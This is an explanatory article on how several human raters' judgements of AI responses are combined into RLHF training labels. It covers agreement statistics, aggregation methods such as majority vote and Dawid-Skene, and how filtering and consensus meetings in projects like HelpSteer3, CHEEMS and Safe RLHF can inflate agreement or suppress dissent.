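# Consensus rating of AI training responses, and how social dynamics can distort it

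## Why one case gets several raters

In consensus rating, several people judge the same answer from an AI system. Where they differ, a fixed rule, another person or a discussion produces a single judgement for the record. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these judgements to train the models towards the kind of answer people prefer, and also to test them. Google, for instance, told the Guardian that its contracted raters help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect the models, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*.

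A rater is a person who judges an AI system's responses against written guidelines. Companies also call raters annotators or labelers. A case is one item to rate, usually a prompt (the user's request) with one or two responses. The label is the single final judgement recorded for the case.

Paying three people to rate the same case is justified because people often disagree about AI responses, both with each other and with their own earlier answers. But when raters have to agree on one label, they can also influence one another. The group may follow a confident rater who is wrong, and a tired rater may give in to end the argument. Most research on these effects comes from exam scoring, medicine, grant review and group psychology, so it is uncertain how well it applies to AI work.

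### From prompt to reward model

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to study how raters read. Raters decided which of two responses was more helpful, moving the mouse over blurred text to uncover it, which recorded where they lingered. In one case, a user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, added that mayonnaise has a use as a weapon, and offered further recipes. One rater lingered on the weapon remark but still chose the mayonnaise response.

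Such a judgement is a preference comparison, in which the rater decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and sometimes by how much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, raters had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Some developers also ask raters for reasons. The chip maker NVIDIA has published HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each with scores and short explanations from up to three raters.

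The choice then becomes part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) breaks into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, raters compare or rank responses. Second, if several people rated the same case, the developer combines their judgements. Third, the developer uses the resulting labels to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any response. Fourth, reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels.

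A reward model learns from comparisons through a short formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

R is the score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. During training, the developer penalises the model by −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), the form that *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) uses. Suppose the model scores the teriyaki response one point above the mayonnaise response. The penalty is 0.31 if the label favours teriyaki and 1.31 if it favours mayonnaise. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. This basic formula has no term for whether the rater was sure, hurried or mistaken.

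### Why raters disagree

De Langis and colleagues took their 1,000 pairs from a dataset made by the AI company Anthropic, in which one rater had judged each pair, and had three new people judge each one. The new raters agreed with the original label 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Raters disagree like this for several reasons, and adding a second rater helps with only some of them.

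The simplest cause of a wrong rating is a slip, such as when the rater misreads, clicks on the wrong side or stops paying attention. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF labels may not reflect genuine preferences, describes an AI response that repeated the user's prompt word for word. One rater gave it 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 47 probably came from careless reading.

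A second rater is good at catching slips. Suppose each rater independently mislabels 10% of clear-cut cases. With one rater, 10% of the labels are wrong and nobody notices. With two, the raters disagree on 18% of cases, which somebody can review, and both are wrong on only 1%. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, but raters tend to be careless in the same places. De Langis and colleagues found that the words raters skip cluster near the ends of responses, especially in the response they go on to reject. Two raters may well both miss an error in a response's last sentence.

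Even careful raters disagree when a guideline is unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that when raters are asked which response is more "helpful", one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for advice to act on. The same problem occurs in tasks that look factual. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites image labelers who differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Adding a second rater can reveal that a guideline is unclear, unless both raters happen to read it the same way, but only whoever wrote the guideline can fix it. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the HelpSteer team gave its raters fuller guidelines, more examples and more training.

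Other disagreements persist even when raters pay close attention and the guideline is clear. Suppose a user asks whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the AI system answers neutrally. A rater who wants AI systems to stay out of such judgements will find the answer balanced, while one who wants a straight reply will find it evasive. The same person can also waver between the two views. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data gave the same neutral answer 87 points once and 54 another time. A second rater has no error to correct in such cases, so additional raters only improve the estimate of how opinion divides. Fleisig and colleagues argue that there may be no true label where reasonable people fully understand the task and still differ, and Wu cites *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 study that traced splits in over 30% of examples to systematic causes.

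A developer can rarely tell from a split alone which cause produced it, but how the raters read the responses offers a hint. In the mouse-tracking data, raters who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed with their colleagues more often, which suggests that many splits occur in cases where the raters themselves were undecided.

### How steady a single rating is

If raters make mistakes and are sometimes unsure, some of their judgements should change when they see a case again. Participants in the memory study compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One response in each pair was written with access to their personal memories and the other without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of pairs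 (34 of 46) when their first verdict had been "much better", and in 58.6% (17 of 29) when it had been "slightly better".

The other 24 comparisons may not all be reversals, since a rater may have moved to "about the same". The sample is also small, so a rough 95% interval around the 68% runs from 57% to 79%, and chance could explain the difference between strong and slight preferences. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, and nobody was better placed to know what they preferred. Because of this pattern, the researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons.

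Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in two existing datasets: PRISM, where people score AI responses, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a prompt is. Neither was designed as a repeat test, so the researchers used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers to find pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, which is close to one standard deviation of a rater's own score changes.

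By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) were inconsistent, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. The raters who contributed the most pairs must therefore have been much more consistent than the typical rater. The median figure needs caution, because a rater with only two pairs reaches 50% with a single conflict. In 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical, so no difference in the text can explain the change in rating. One rater scored a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

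PluriHarms gave a higher pooled figure, 35.7%, but it is based on only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs the prompts differ in meaning, so a careful rater should score them differently. On the three pairs whose prompts mean the same thing, 29.2% of ratings moved by more than 15 points. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

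Tasks differ a good deal in how stable the ratings are:

- In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in AI systems, one rater returned to their own conversation weeks later and reproduced 60% of their pairwise choices. It is a single person and a single conversation.
- Two people who judged sentences from research papers for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) kept 61 and 67 of 80 labels on hidden repeats.
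- Raters who scored how similar two AI responses were, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), stayed highly consistent after a substantial delay, even with the order of the responses reversed.

Similarity is an easier thing to judge than preference, and that may explain the last result.

Wu had fifty raters compare AI responses and then explain their choices in writing. On four of each rater's twenty comparisons, the screen secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Raters noticed 9% of these 200 swaps. One rater defended a reply that confused Lucifer with a planet as "specific and accurate", despite having chosen the other reply. The experiment shows that a fluent written reason is weak evidence that the rater holds the recorded preference, which matters for any procedure that asks raters to defend their choices to colleagues. It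 does not show that people would choose differently on a second look, because nobody asked them to choose again.

### Measuring agreement

Two raters choose the same response in 70 of 100 comparisons. That sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would match on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, takes this into account. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

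κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them picks each option. If both choose A half the time, P_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The raters' kappa is 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict.

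Kappa depends heavily on how often the raters pick each option. Had both raters picked A 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same 70 matches would give a kappa of only 0.06. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two people checked 200 pairs of test material. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but kappa was 0, because someone who accepts everything would agree with the second rater that often by chance. This doesn't mean they rated badly, since with almost no rejected pairs there is almost no evidence of whether the two would reject the same ones.

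For more than two raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 and 1 mean the same as they do in the two-rater measure. Alpha was 0.25 among the three raters per pair in the mouse-tracking study. Low agreement is common in this work, but some projects get much higher agreement. Human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 response pairs in *TaP* (2025), and the scores of nine raters had an average correlation of 0.967 in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026).

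Alpha can also be used to compare how consistent raters are with themselves and with each other. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in texts and later repeated part of the task. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442, while agreement between different people was about 0.32. The task was not rating AI responses. If the pattern carries over, much of the apparent disagreement between two raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency, and the rest is a difference between people that one rater's repeated ratings would not reveal.

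### From several ratings to one label

When raters differ, a developer that wants one label has to choose a procedure. Aggregation combines independent ratings by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, without discussion. Some developers first filter out cases or raters with too much disagreement. Adjudication gives another person the authority to decide the disagreement. In a consensus meeting, the raters who disagree discuss the case and try to agree on one label. In a calibration session, raters discuss sample cases to align their future judgements.

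All of these can raise the agreement that a project reports. Agreement is evidence of consistency, but James stresses that consistent raters may still be measuring the wrong thing. If a guideline wrongly favours longer answers, raters who follow it will agree on the wrong ratings. Kappa does not correct for this, because it subtracts only the agreement expected by chance. In the mouse-tracking study, raters who agreed had read no more of the text than raters who disagreed. A lone dissenter may be the person who knows most. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a rater from an affected community who understands the context of a remark better than the majority does.

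Whether raters should agree depends on their role. Coyne distinguishes three models. In the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers and should answer as the designers would. In the evidence model, they supply information the designers lack, either about facts or about public opinion. In the authority model, they decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the population. High agreement is a sensible check when raters apply the designers' standard or report on facts, because there is one correct answer. But when they represent a divided public, high agreement may mean that the developer picked too narrow a group.

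In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. They screened applicants partly by agreement with their own judgements, with 75% as a soft cut-off, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. In a project that same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them by agreement, but they too discussed hard cases with raters in a chat channel. Coyne objects that this channel diluted the independent judgement the raters were there to provide. He also criticises OpenAI's instructions, which called for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" responses without making clear whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. He suspects such gaps partly explain why agreement in this field is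 so often low.

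## Combining independent ratings into one label

When raters work alone and disagree, a developer can use a fixed rule to combine their ratings into one label. The common rules are a majority vote, an average, and a statistical method that first estimates how reliable each rater is. Any of these can give a better label than a single rater, provided the raters do not all make the same mistakes.

### Majority vote and averaging

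In a majority vote, the label is the option that most raters chose. Suppose three raters judge a case that has a right answer, each has a 70% chance of finding it, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such raters, it is right 83.7% of the time.

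Voting only helps if raters are right more often than wrong. Some cases mislead most people, for example when a false answer sounds fluent and a true one sounds clumsy. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right on such a case, the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater.

A vote also ignores how strongly people feel. On a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), three raters might give −1, −1 and 3. The first response wins the vote by two to one, but the average is 0.33, a slight lean towards the second. Averaging takes the strength of the third rater's preference into account, but it also gives extra weight to anyone who habitually picks extreme scores.

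### The Dawid-Skene method

Both rules treat all raters as equally reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. The method, developed for errors in patient records, describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the rater gives each possible answer for each true label.

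The table matters because raters make some kinds of error more than others. A rater might mark 95% of safe conversations as safe but catch only half of the unsafe ones. An "unsafe" from this rater is much stronger evidence than a "safe". The rater is ten times as likely to answer "unsafe" for an unsafe conversation as for a safe one (50% against 5%), but only about twice as likely to answer "safe" for a safe conversation as for an unsafe one (95% against 50%).

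Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Make a first guess at the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out each rater's error rates, along with how common each label is.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

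In step 2, cases count in proportion to their probability, so a case that is 80% likely to be A counts as 0.8 of an A case. If the A cases add up to 50 and a rater answered B on 20 of them, that rater's error rate on A cases is 40%. For step 3, suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chose A, while two others are right 60% of the time and chose B. If A and B are equally common, the calculation is:

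A: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of A is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although the majority chose B. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that this step is a weighted vote, with weights that come from the logarithms of the error rates. Here the accurate rater has a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.41 each.

Developers also get a probability for each label, not just the winner that a majority vote gives. *Annotation, disagreement, and consensus* summarises a 2014 study by Passonneau and Carpenter, who valued this measure of certainty and collected their ratings at less than half the cost of the conventional approach.

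The method assumes that raters behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). The first assumption is doubtful. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues had 19 people rate chatbot conversations for safety in two rounds, four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

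A failure of the second assumption can do more damage. Suppose two raters both mistake a confident tone for accuracy, and a third does not. The first guess, made by majority vote, is then wrong. Step 2 rates the two as accurate and the third as unreliable, and step 3 reduces the third rater's weight. Each further round can increase the probability that the method assigns to the wrong answer.

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model does not account for how hard a case is, and that with K possible answers it needs K(K − 1) error rates per rater, or 30 for six answers. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 used over 6,400 raters, which given the dataset's size means roughly 20 to 30 ratings per person, so the method would have about as many unknowns as ratings. It suits projects in which a few people rate a great many cases, or in which some true labels are already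 known. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), researchers used it to combine the labels of two AI classifiers. With only two, a disagreement does not show which is wrong, and the researchers started the procedure from 400 labels made by people.

Finally, the method assumes that each case has one true label. When raters disagree about a conversation because their values differ, the method counts the minority view as error.

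### Why independence matters

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. They read the same guidelines, take the same training and, according to the mouse-tracking study, tend to skip the same parts of a response. The correlation r between two raters' errors measures this overlap. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

If n raters have errors of equal variance s², the error variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For m fully independent raters it would be s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

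n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five raters with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3, independent raters. Twenty are equivalent to 3.0. Adding more raters never raises this effective number above 1/r, which is 3.3 here. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses this limit to argue for small panels of AI raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI raters had an effective number of 2.18.

Correlation also makes unanimous votes less reliable. Suppose the three raters are still each right 70% of the time, but in 30% of cases the same feature of a response sways them all to the same answer, right or wrong. In the other cases they judge independently. This makes r = 0.3. The majority is then right 75.9% of the time, slightly less than the 78.4% for independent raters. But unanimous votes are right only 81% of the time, while a developer who assumed independence would expect 93%.

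### How NVIDIA makes a HelpSteer3 label

NVIDIA's researchers average their ratings, but first they discard the ones that agree least with the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes the procedure:

1. Three to five raters judge each pair of responses independently. They choose −3, −2 or −1 if the first response is much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 or 3 if the second is slightly better, better or much better. They can also mark neither response as valid. Each rater justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words.
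2. The researchers remove the pair if any rater marked neither response as valid.
3. They keep the three ratings that are closest together.
4. They remove the pair if these three ratings span more than two points.
5. They average the three ratings and round to the nearest whole number.
6. They publish pairs with a label of 0 but leave them out of reward-model training.

Raters cannot choose 0 themselves. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left 0 out of the same scale in an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, to stop raters from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. Averaging the ratings can still produce a 0. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 have a mean of −0.33, which rounds to 0, though two of the three raters preferred the first response. In that dataset, 22% of the samples ended up at 0.

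Suppose that five raters give −2, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The closest three are 1, 1 and 2. Their mean is 1.33, so the label is 1, meaning that the second response is slightly better. The mean of all five ratings is exactly 1, so discarding two of them did not change the label. But the reward model receives the same label as if all five raters had chosen 1, which doesn't show that one preferred the first response and another found the second much better. A soft label, which records how the ratings divided, would have shown 80% for the second response.

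With other ratings, selecting the closest three does change the label. If five raters give −3, −2, 2, 3 and 3, the closest three are 2, 3 and 3, and the label is 3. The mean of all five is 0.6, which would round to 1. Discarding the ratings of the two people who clearly preferred the first response turns a slight preference for the second into the strongest label on the scale.

Step 4 cannot catch this case. The scale has no 0, so at least three of any five ratings lie on the same side, and ratings on the same side never differ by more than two points. A pair with five valid ratings therefore always passes, however divided the raters are, and the test can only remove pairs with three or four ratings. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the ratings are −3, −1, 2 and 3. This pair fails because its closest three ratings span four points, but any valid fifth rating would have made it pass.

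Rating habits may also differ between the companies that supply the raters. For HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters handled general, science and coding prompts and mostly produced labels near −2 and 2, while Translated's raters handled prompts in languages other than English and produced labels clustered around 0. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Scale AI's raters had produced labels clustered around 0 for the earlier dataset, so the choice of contractor is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If a contractor teaches all its raters the same habit, using five of them instead of three will not remove it.

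### When selection creates agreement

The kappa for HelpSteer3 is 0.890, which is very high for preference ratings. NVIDIA's researchers credit strict recruitment and quality control, but also the removal of outlying ratings and contested pairs before they calculated the figure.

Selecting ratings this way raises agreement whether or not the ratings are good. If five raters each toss a coin instead of reading the two responses, at least three of them will always choose the same one. A developer who keeps the three ratings that agree most will therefore observe 100% agreement. Agreement by chance is 50%, so kappa is 1, the highest possible value.

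NVIDIA published the agreement figures before and after selection for two earlier datasets. For the first, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people scored single responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Both sets of figures use a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

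| Dataset | What the figure covers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | First ratings collected | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | After clearer guidelines, removal of some raters and selection of the closest three ratings | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | After removal of samples with wide disagreement | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All ratings | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Closest three ratings, without samples spanning more than two points | 0.843 |
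| HelpSteer2-Preference | The same, without labels of 0 | 0.878 |

Some of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 is probably real improvement. NVIDIA and its contractor clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as judging helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. At least two people reviewed each rating. When three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more rated the sample. But the researchers then kept only the closest three ratings, and the contractor removed the ratings of people it considered untrustworthy and people who consistently disagreed with others. The published figures do not separate the effect of better guidelines from that of these exclusions.

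The next increase, from 0.706 to 0.791, came entirely from removing the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. By the end, the researchers and the contractor had excluded about half of all the ratings collected.

The preference data give the cleanest comparison, because the figure rose from 0.489 to 0.878 without anyone rating anything again. The whole increase comes from choosing which ratings and cases to count. The higher figure describes how consistent the training data are, so 0.489 is still the relevant figure for how well two raters agree when they judge a new case.

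Filtering makes sense because some outlying ratings are mistakes. The researchers also worried that inconsistent scores would make it harder for a reward model to learn what makes a response good. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models favour the better of two responses, a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, while the same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. The two datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison does not show how much the filtering contributed.

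A filter based on disagreement removes opinions as well as mistakes. Wang and colleagues chose the two-point limit partly because they acknowledged that raters may differ in their individual preferences. Removing people who consistently disagree with others is riskier than removing single ratings, because it discards all of a well-informed dissenter's ratings.

### How many raters a case needs

Most datasets have only three to five ratings per case, so researchers need cases rated by many more people to see how much a small group misses. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each person answered 16 questions per conversation, and a single "yes" to any kind of harm made that person's overall rating "unsafe". The researchers excluded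 19 people for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), a report of a lecture by Aroyo, about 20% of the conversations were ambiguous, meaning they received very similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" ratings. The share was 23% to 35% with 20 to 50 raters, and around 40% or more with fewer than 20. AIhub gives no exact cut-off for "similar". The conversations were deliberately provocative, so ordinary ones would probably divide people less often.

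Much of the extra ambiguity in small groups may be due to chance. Suppose 70% of people would call a conversation safe. Five raters will split three to two, one way or the other, 44% of the time, which makes the case look contested. A hundred raters will split 60 to 40 or closer only about 2% of the time.

A small group of raters can also miss a real division of opinion. In the two-round safety study, 40 people rated each of 990 conversations, and in about a quarter of these both "safe" and "unsafe" received between 15 and 25 votes. If opinion is evenly divided, three raters will all agree a quarter of the time. Aroyo and colleagues therefore warn that even unanimous labels may be unreliable when few people rate each case.

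A larger group gives a better estimate of what people like those raters think, which may not be what the developer wants to know. In the DICES data, the crowd's majority label differed from a trust and safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Adding more raters would not settle which label is the better guide, because that depends on whether the raters are meant to represent the company or the public, a distinction Coyne draws.

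When raters score on a scale, a developer can use a small trial to estimate how many ratings each item needs. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing by AI systems, applies the formula to an earlier collection of drawings that people had rated for creativity, where ρ was 0.39. At that correlation, one rating has a reliability of 0.39, an average of three has 0.66, and an average of eight has 0.84. Five ratings would reach the researchers' target of 0.75. For the drawings in their own test, they planned from the low end of their estimates and collected twelve ratings each.

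A high correlation is a good sign in this formula, where it normally means that raters are responding to the same real differences, but a bad sign in the formula for the effective number of raters, where r measures shared errors. A developer cannot tell from the ratings alone which kind of correlation they have.

Tests that compare two AI models can need far more ratings per case. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated a test in which one model matched human opinion and the other was slightly worse. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per case were not enough to detect the difference reliably. With a fixed total number of ratings, it could be better to collect as many as 100 on each of a few cases than a few on each of many cases.

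*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with samples from the real DICES ratings. The researchers randomly altered 30% of one model's answers and looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference. Most measures needed 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. In a dataset of toxic comments, by contrast, one rating per comment was enough to detect a difference in accuracy. Ignoring the fact that the same people rated every DICES conversation made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 5,000 ratings in total, doing so lowered the p-value for accuracy (the probability of a difference this large if the models were equally good) from 0.045 to 0.019.

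Other evidence favours spending the money on more cases. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating n documents once each with rating half as many twice each. The single ratings gave more stable rankings of the systems under test. The researchers had only three ratings per document, so they could not test 40. For training data, Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lin and others, who argued that new cases with one rating each are worth more than extra ratings on old ones. A reward model can average out some random errors over thousands of similar cases, but not a preference that most raters share.

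## How consensus meetings settle disagreements

In a consensus meeting, raters can find out why they gave opposite ratings, whereas a fixed rule can only combine the ratings. One rater can point out a sentence that the other overlooked, which may settle the disagreement in a minute.

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fuller published accounts of these meetings. For the paper, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu built one dataset to test Chinese reward models and another to train them.

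### The Cheems procedure

The project employed 29 professional raters, all with a bachelor's degree. Each comparison covered three responses to the same prompt, and raters could look up facts as they worked. The average rater finished about 40 comparisons in eight hours.

Raters first scored each response against written criteria. If two responses had the same score, the rater compared them directly and decided which was better or that they were equally good. Raters also had to highlight the passages that contained problems. Wen and colleagues then describe these steps:

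1. A system assigns each prompt to raters according to their expertise and past performance.
2. Two raters judge it independently, and their judgements must reach 90% agreement.
3. Where they differ, they discuss the case and look for a consensus based on the guidelines, not on personal judgement.
4. If they cannot resolve a significant disagreement, it goes to the data delivery team, the data operations team and finally the algorithm developers.
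5. The delivery team checks 30% of the labels, the operations team makes another 30% check of its own, and the researchers validate the result.

The appendix does not explain what the 90% refers to. A full ranking of five responses contains ten pairs, so two raters could differ on one and still pass. A set of three responses contains only three pairs, so 90% would require complete agreement.

A junior rater who argues from the guidelines can point to something besides their own opinion. This helps less where the general guidelines lack detailed criteria. When responses had equal scores, for example, raters went by overall user preference, and disagreement is likely in such close cases. The project did write more specific criteria for different kinds of prompts, which may fill part of the gap.

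Escalation moves the decision from the people who rated the case to the people who build the model. That fits Coyne's extension model, but if raters are supposed to represent the public, an algorithm developer has no more right to decide the answer than they do.

Discussion also doesn't correct mistakes that both raters make. The project's raters had a slight tendency to prefer the longer response when the difference in length was moderate. Two raters who share this tendency will agree, so nobody will call a meeting. The checks in step 5 might catch the mistake, but if the two teams choose their samples independently, 49% of labels (0.7 × 0.7) will be in neither sample.

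The reviewers work "single-blind", which presumably means they can see the label they are checking. Wen and colleagues say they had too few experienced reviewers for a stricter method. To discourage reviewers from simply agreeing, the researchers mix in cases with known answers, and later reviewers can reject labels that earlier ones approved.

### Which labels went through discussion

The appendix names only CheemsBench as the product of this process. This test for reward models has 2,492 prompts with five responses to each, all labelled by people. People also labelled responses to 3,260 prompts in the training dataset, CheemsPreference. Wen and colleagues write that these raters followed the benchmark's protocol, so they probably held the same discussions. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the larger part of the dataset, which covers 27,861 prompts, and a reward model trained on the human labels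 then filtered GPT-4o's judgements.

The main text describes a second way of handling conflicts, without discussion. The researchers split the five responses to each prompt into five overlapping sets of three and gave the sets to different raters. One rater might put the first response above the second, while another does the reverse. Three judgements might also form a circle, with the first response above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. An algorithm finds these contradictions and gives the responses involved the same rank, whereas the discussion in step 3 can end with a winner.

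Wen and colleagues do not say how they combined the two methods. Perhaps the discussions settled differences between two raters on the same set, and the algorithm resolved contradictions between sets. Either way, the algorithm still had many conflicts to resolve, as the conflict rate was 20% for prompts from public datasets and 22% for prompts from real users.

The human labels seem to have been worth the effort. A reward model trained on 37,618 human comparisons scored 85.2% on the public-dataset prompts in CheemsBench, while one trained on 332,370 unfiltered comparisons by GPT-4o scored 77.8%. But the test labels came from the same protocol as the human training labels, and probably from the same raters, so a model that had learned the raters' shared conventions would score well even if those conventions were wrong. The model trained on human labels also scored higher on RewardBench, an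 outside test in English, with 89.7% against 82.2%. Neither result shows what the discussions contributed, because the researchers did not train a model on human ratings collected without discussion.

### Taking questions to the researchers

An earlier project at Peking University kept the discussion among managers and researchers. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues hired a contractor, which tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' own answers. The contractor's quality-control team collected the ambiguities that raters ran into and took them to the researchers. The two groups met often, at times daily.

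A consensus meeting can settle a question for all later cases as well as the one that raised it. But the published account mentions no raters at the meetings, so a rater who noticed an important detail would have to rely on the quality-control team to pass it on.

Dai and colleagues also removed one cause of disagreement before anyone had to discuss it, by having raters rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one response answers in full while the other refuses and explains the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so raters who must pick one winner have to decide which quality matters more. Agreement between raters was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

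After the contractor's review, the researchers checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. The researchers did not require 100% agreement because it was unrealistic and expensive, and because it could add their own biases to the data. If a batch passed only when every label matched, raters would have good reason to guess what the researchers wanted.

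The 90% and 69% figures are hard to reconcile if each case has one acceptable answer. Two raters who each match the researchers on 90% of cases can differ from each other on at most 20%, so they should agree on at least 80%. The researchers may have approved any ranking they found defensible, even if they would have chosen another. The contractor may also have corrected many labels before the researchers saw them.

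### Agreeing before the work begins

A calibration session is meant to prevent disagreements by settling difficult distinctions before rating begins. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) used one for a test of AI tutors that covers problems such as handing students the answer. Raters read the guidelines and worked examples, then labelled a pilot set alone. Undergraduates and doctoral students labelled 30 items each, and crowd workers labelled 15. Each group then discussed its disagreements, with the crowd workers using a shared document where a moderator replied to them. Raters had to match at least 80% of the pilot's reference answers to go on to the main task.

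In one of the project's examples, a student tells the tutor that they are bored and asks to talk about something else. A rater could label this as a motivation problem or as off-task behaviour, and the project chose off-task behaviour. Once a group has settled the point, its members will label every similar remark the same way. This is efficient if the convention is sound, but an unsound one can spread the same mistake to hundreds of cases.

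In the main task, the undergraduates and doctoral students discussed their remaining differences in real time, and a senior researcher settled any they could not resolve. Three of the crowd workers labelled each item without discussing it, and the majority decided the label. The 4.2% of cases where all three gave different answers also went to the senior researcher.

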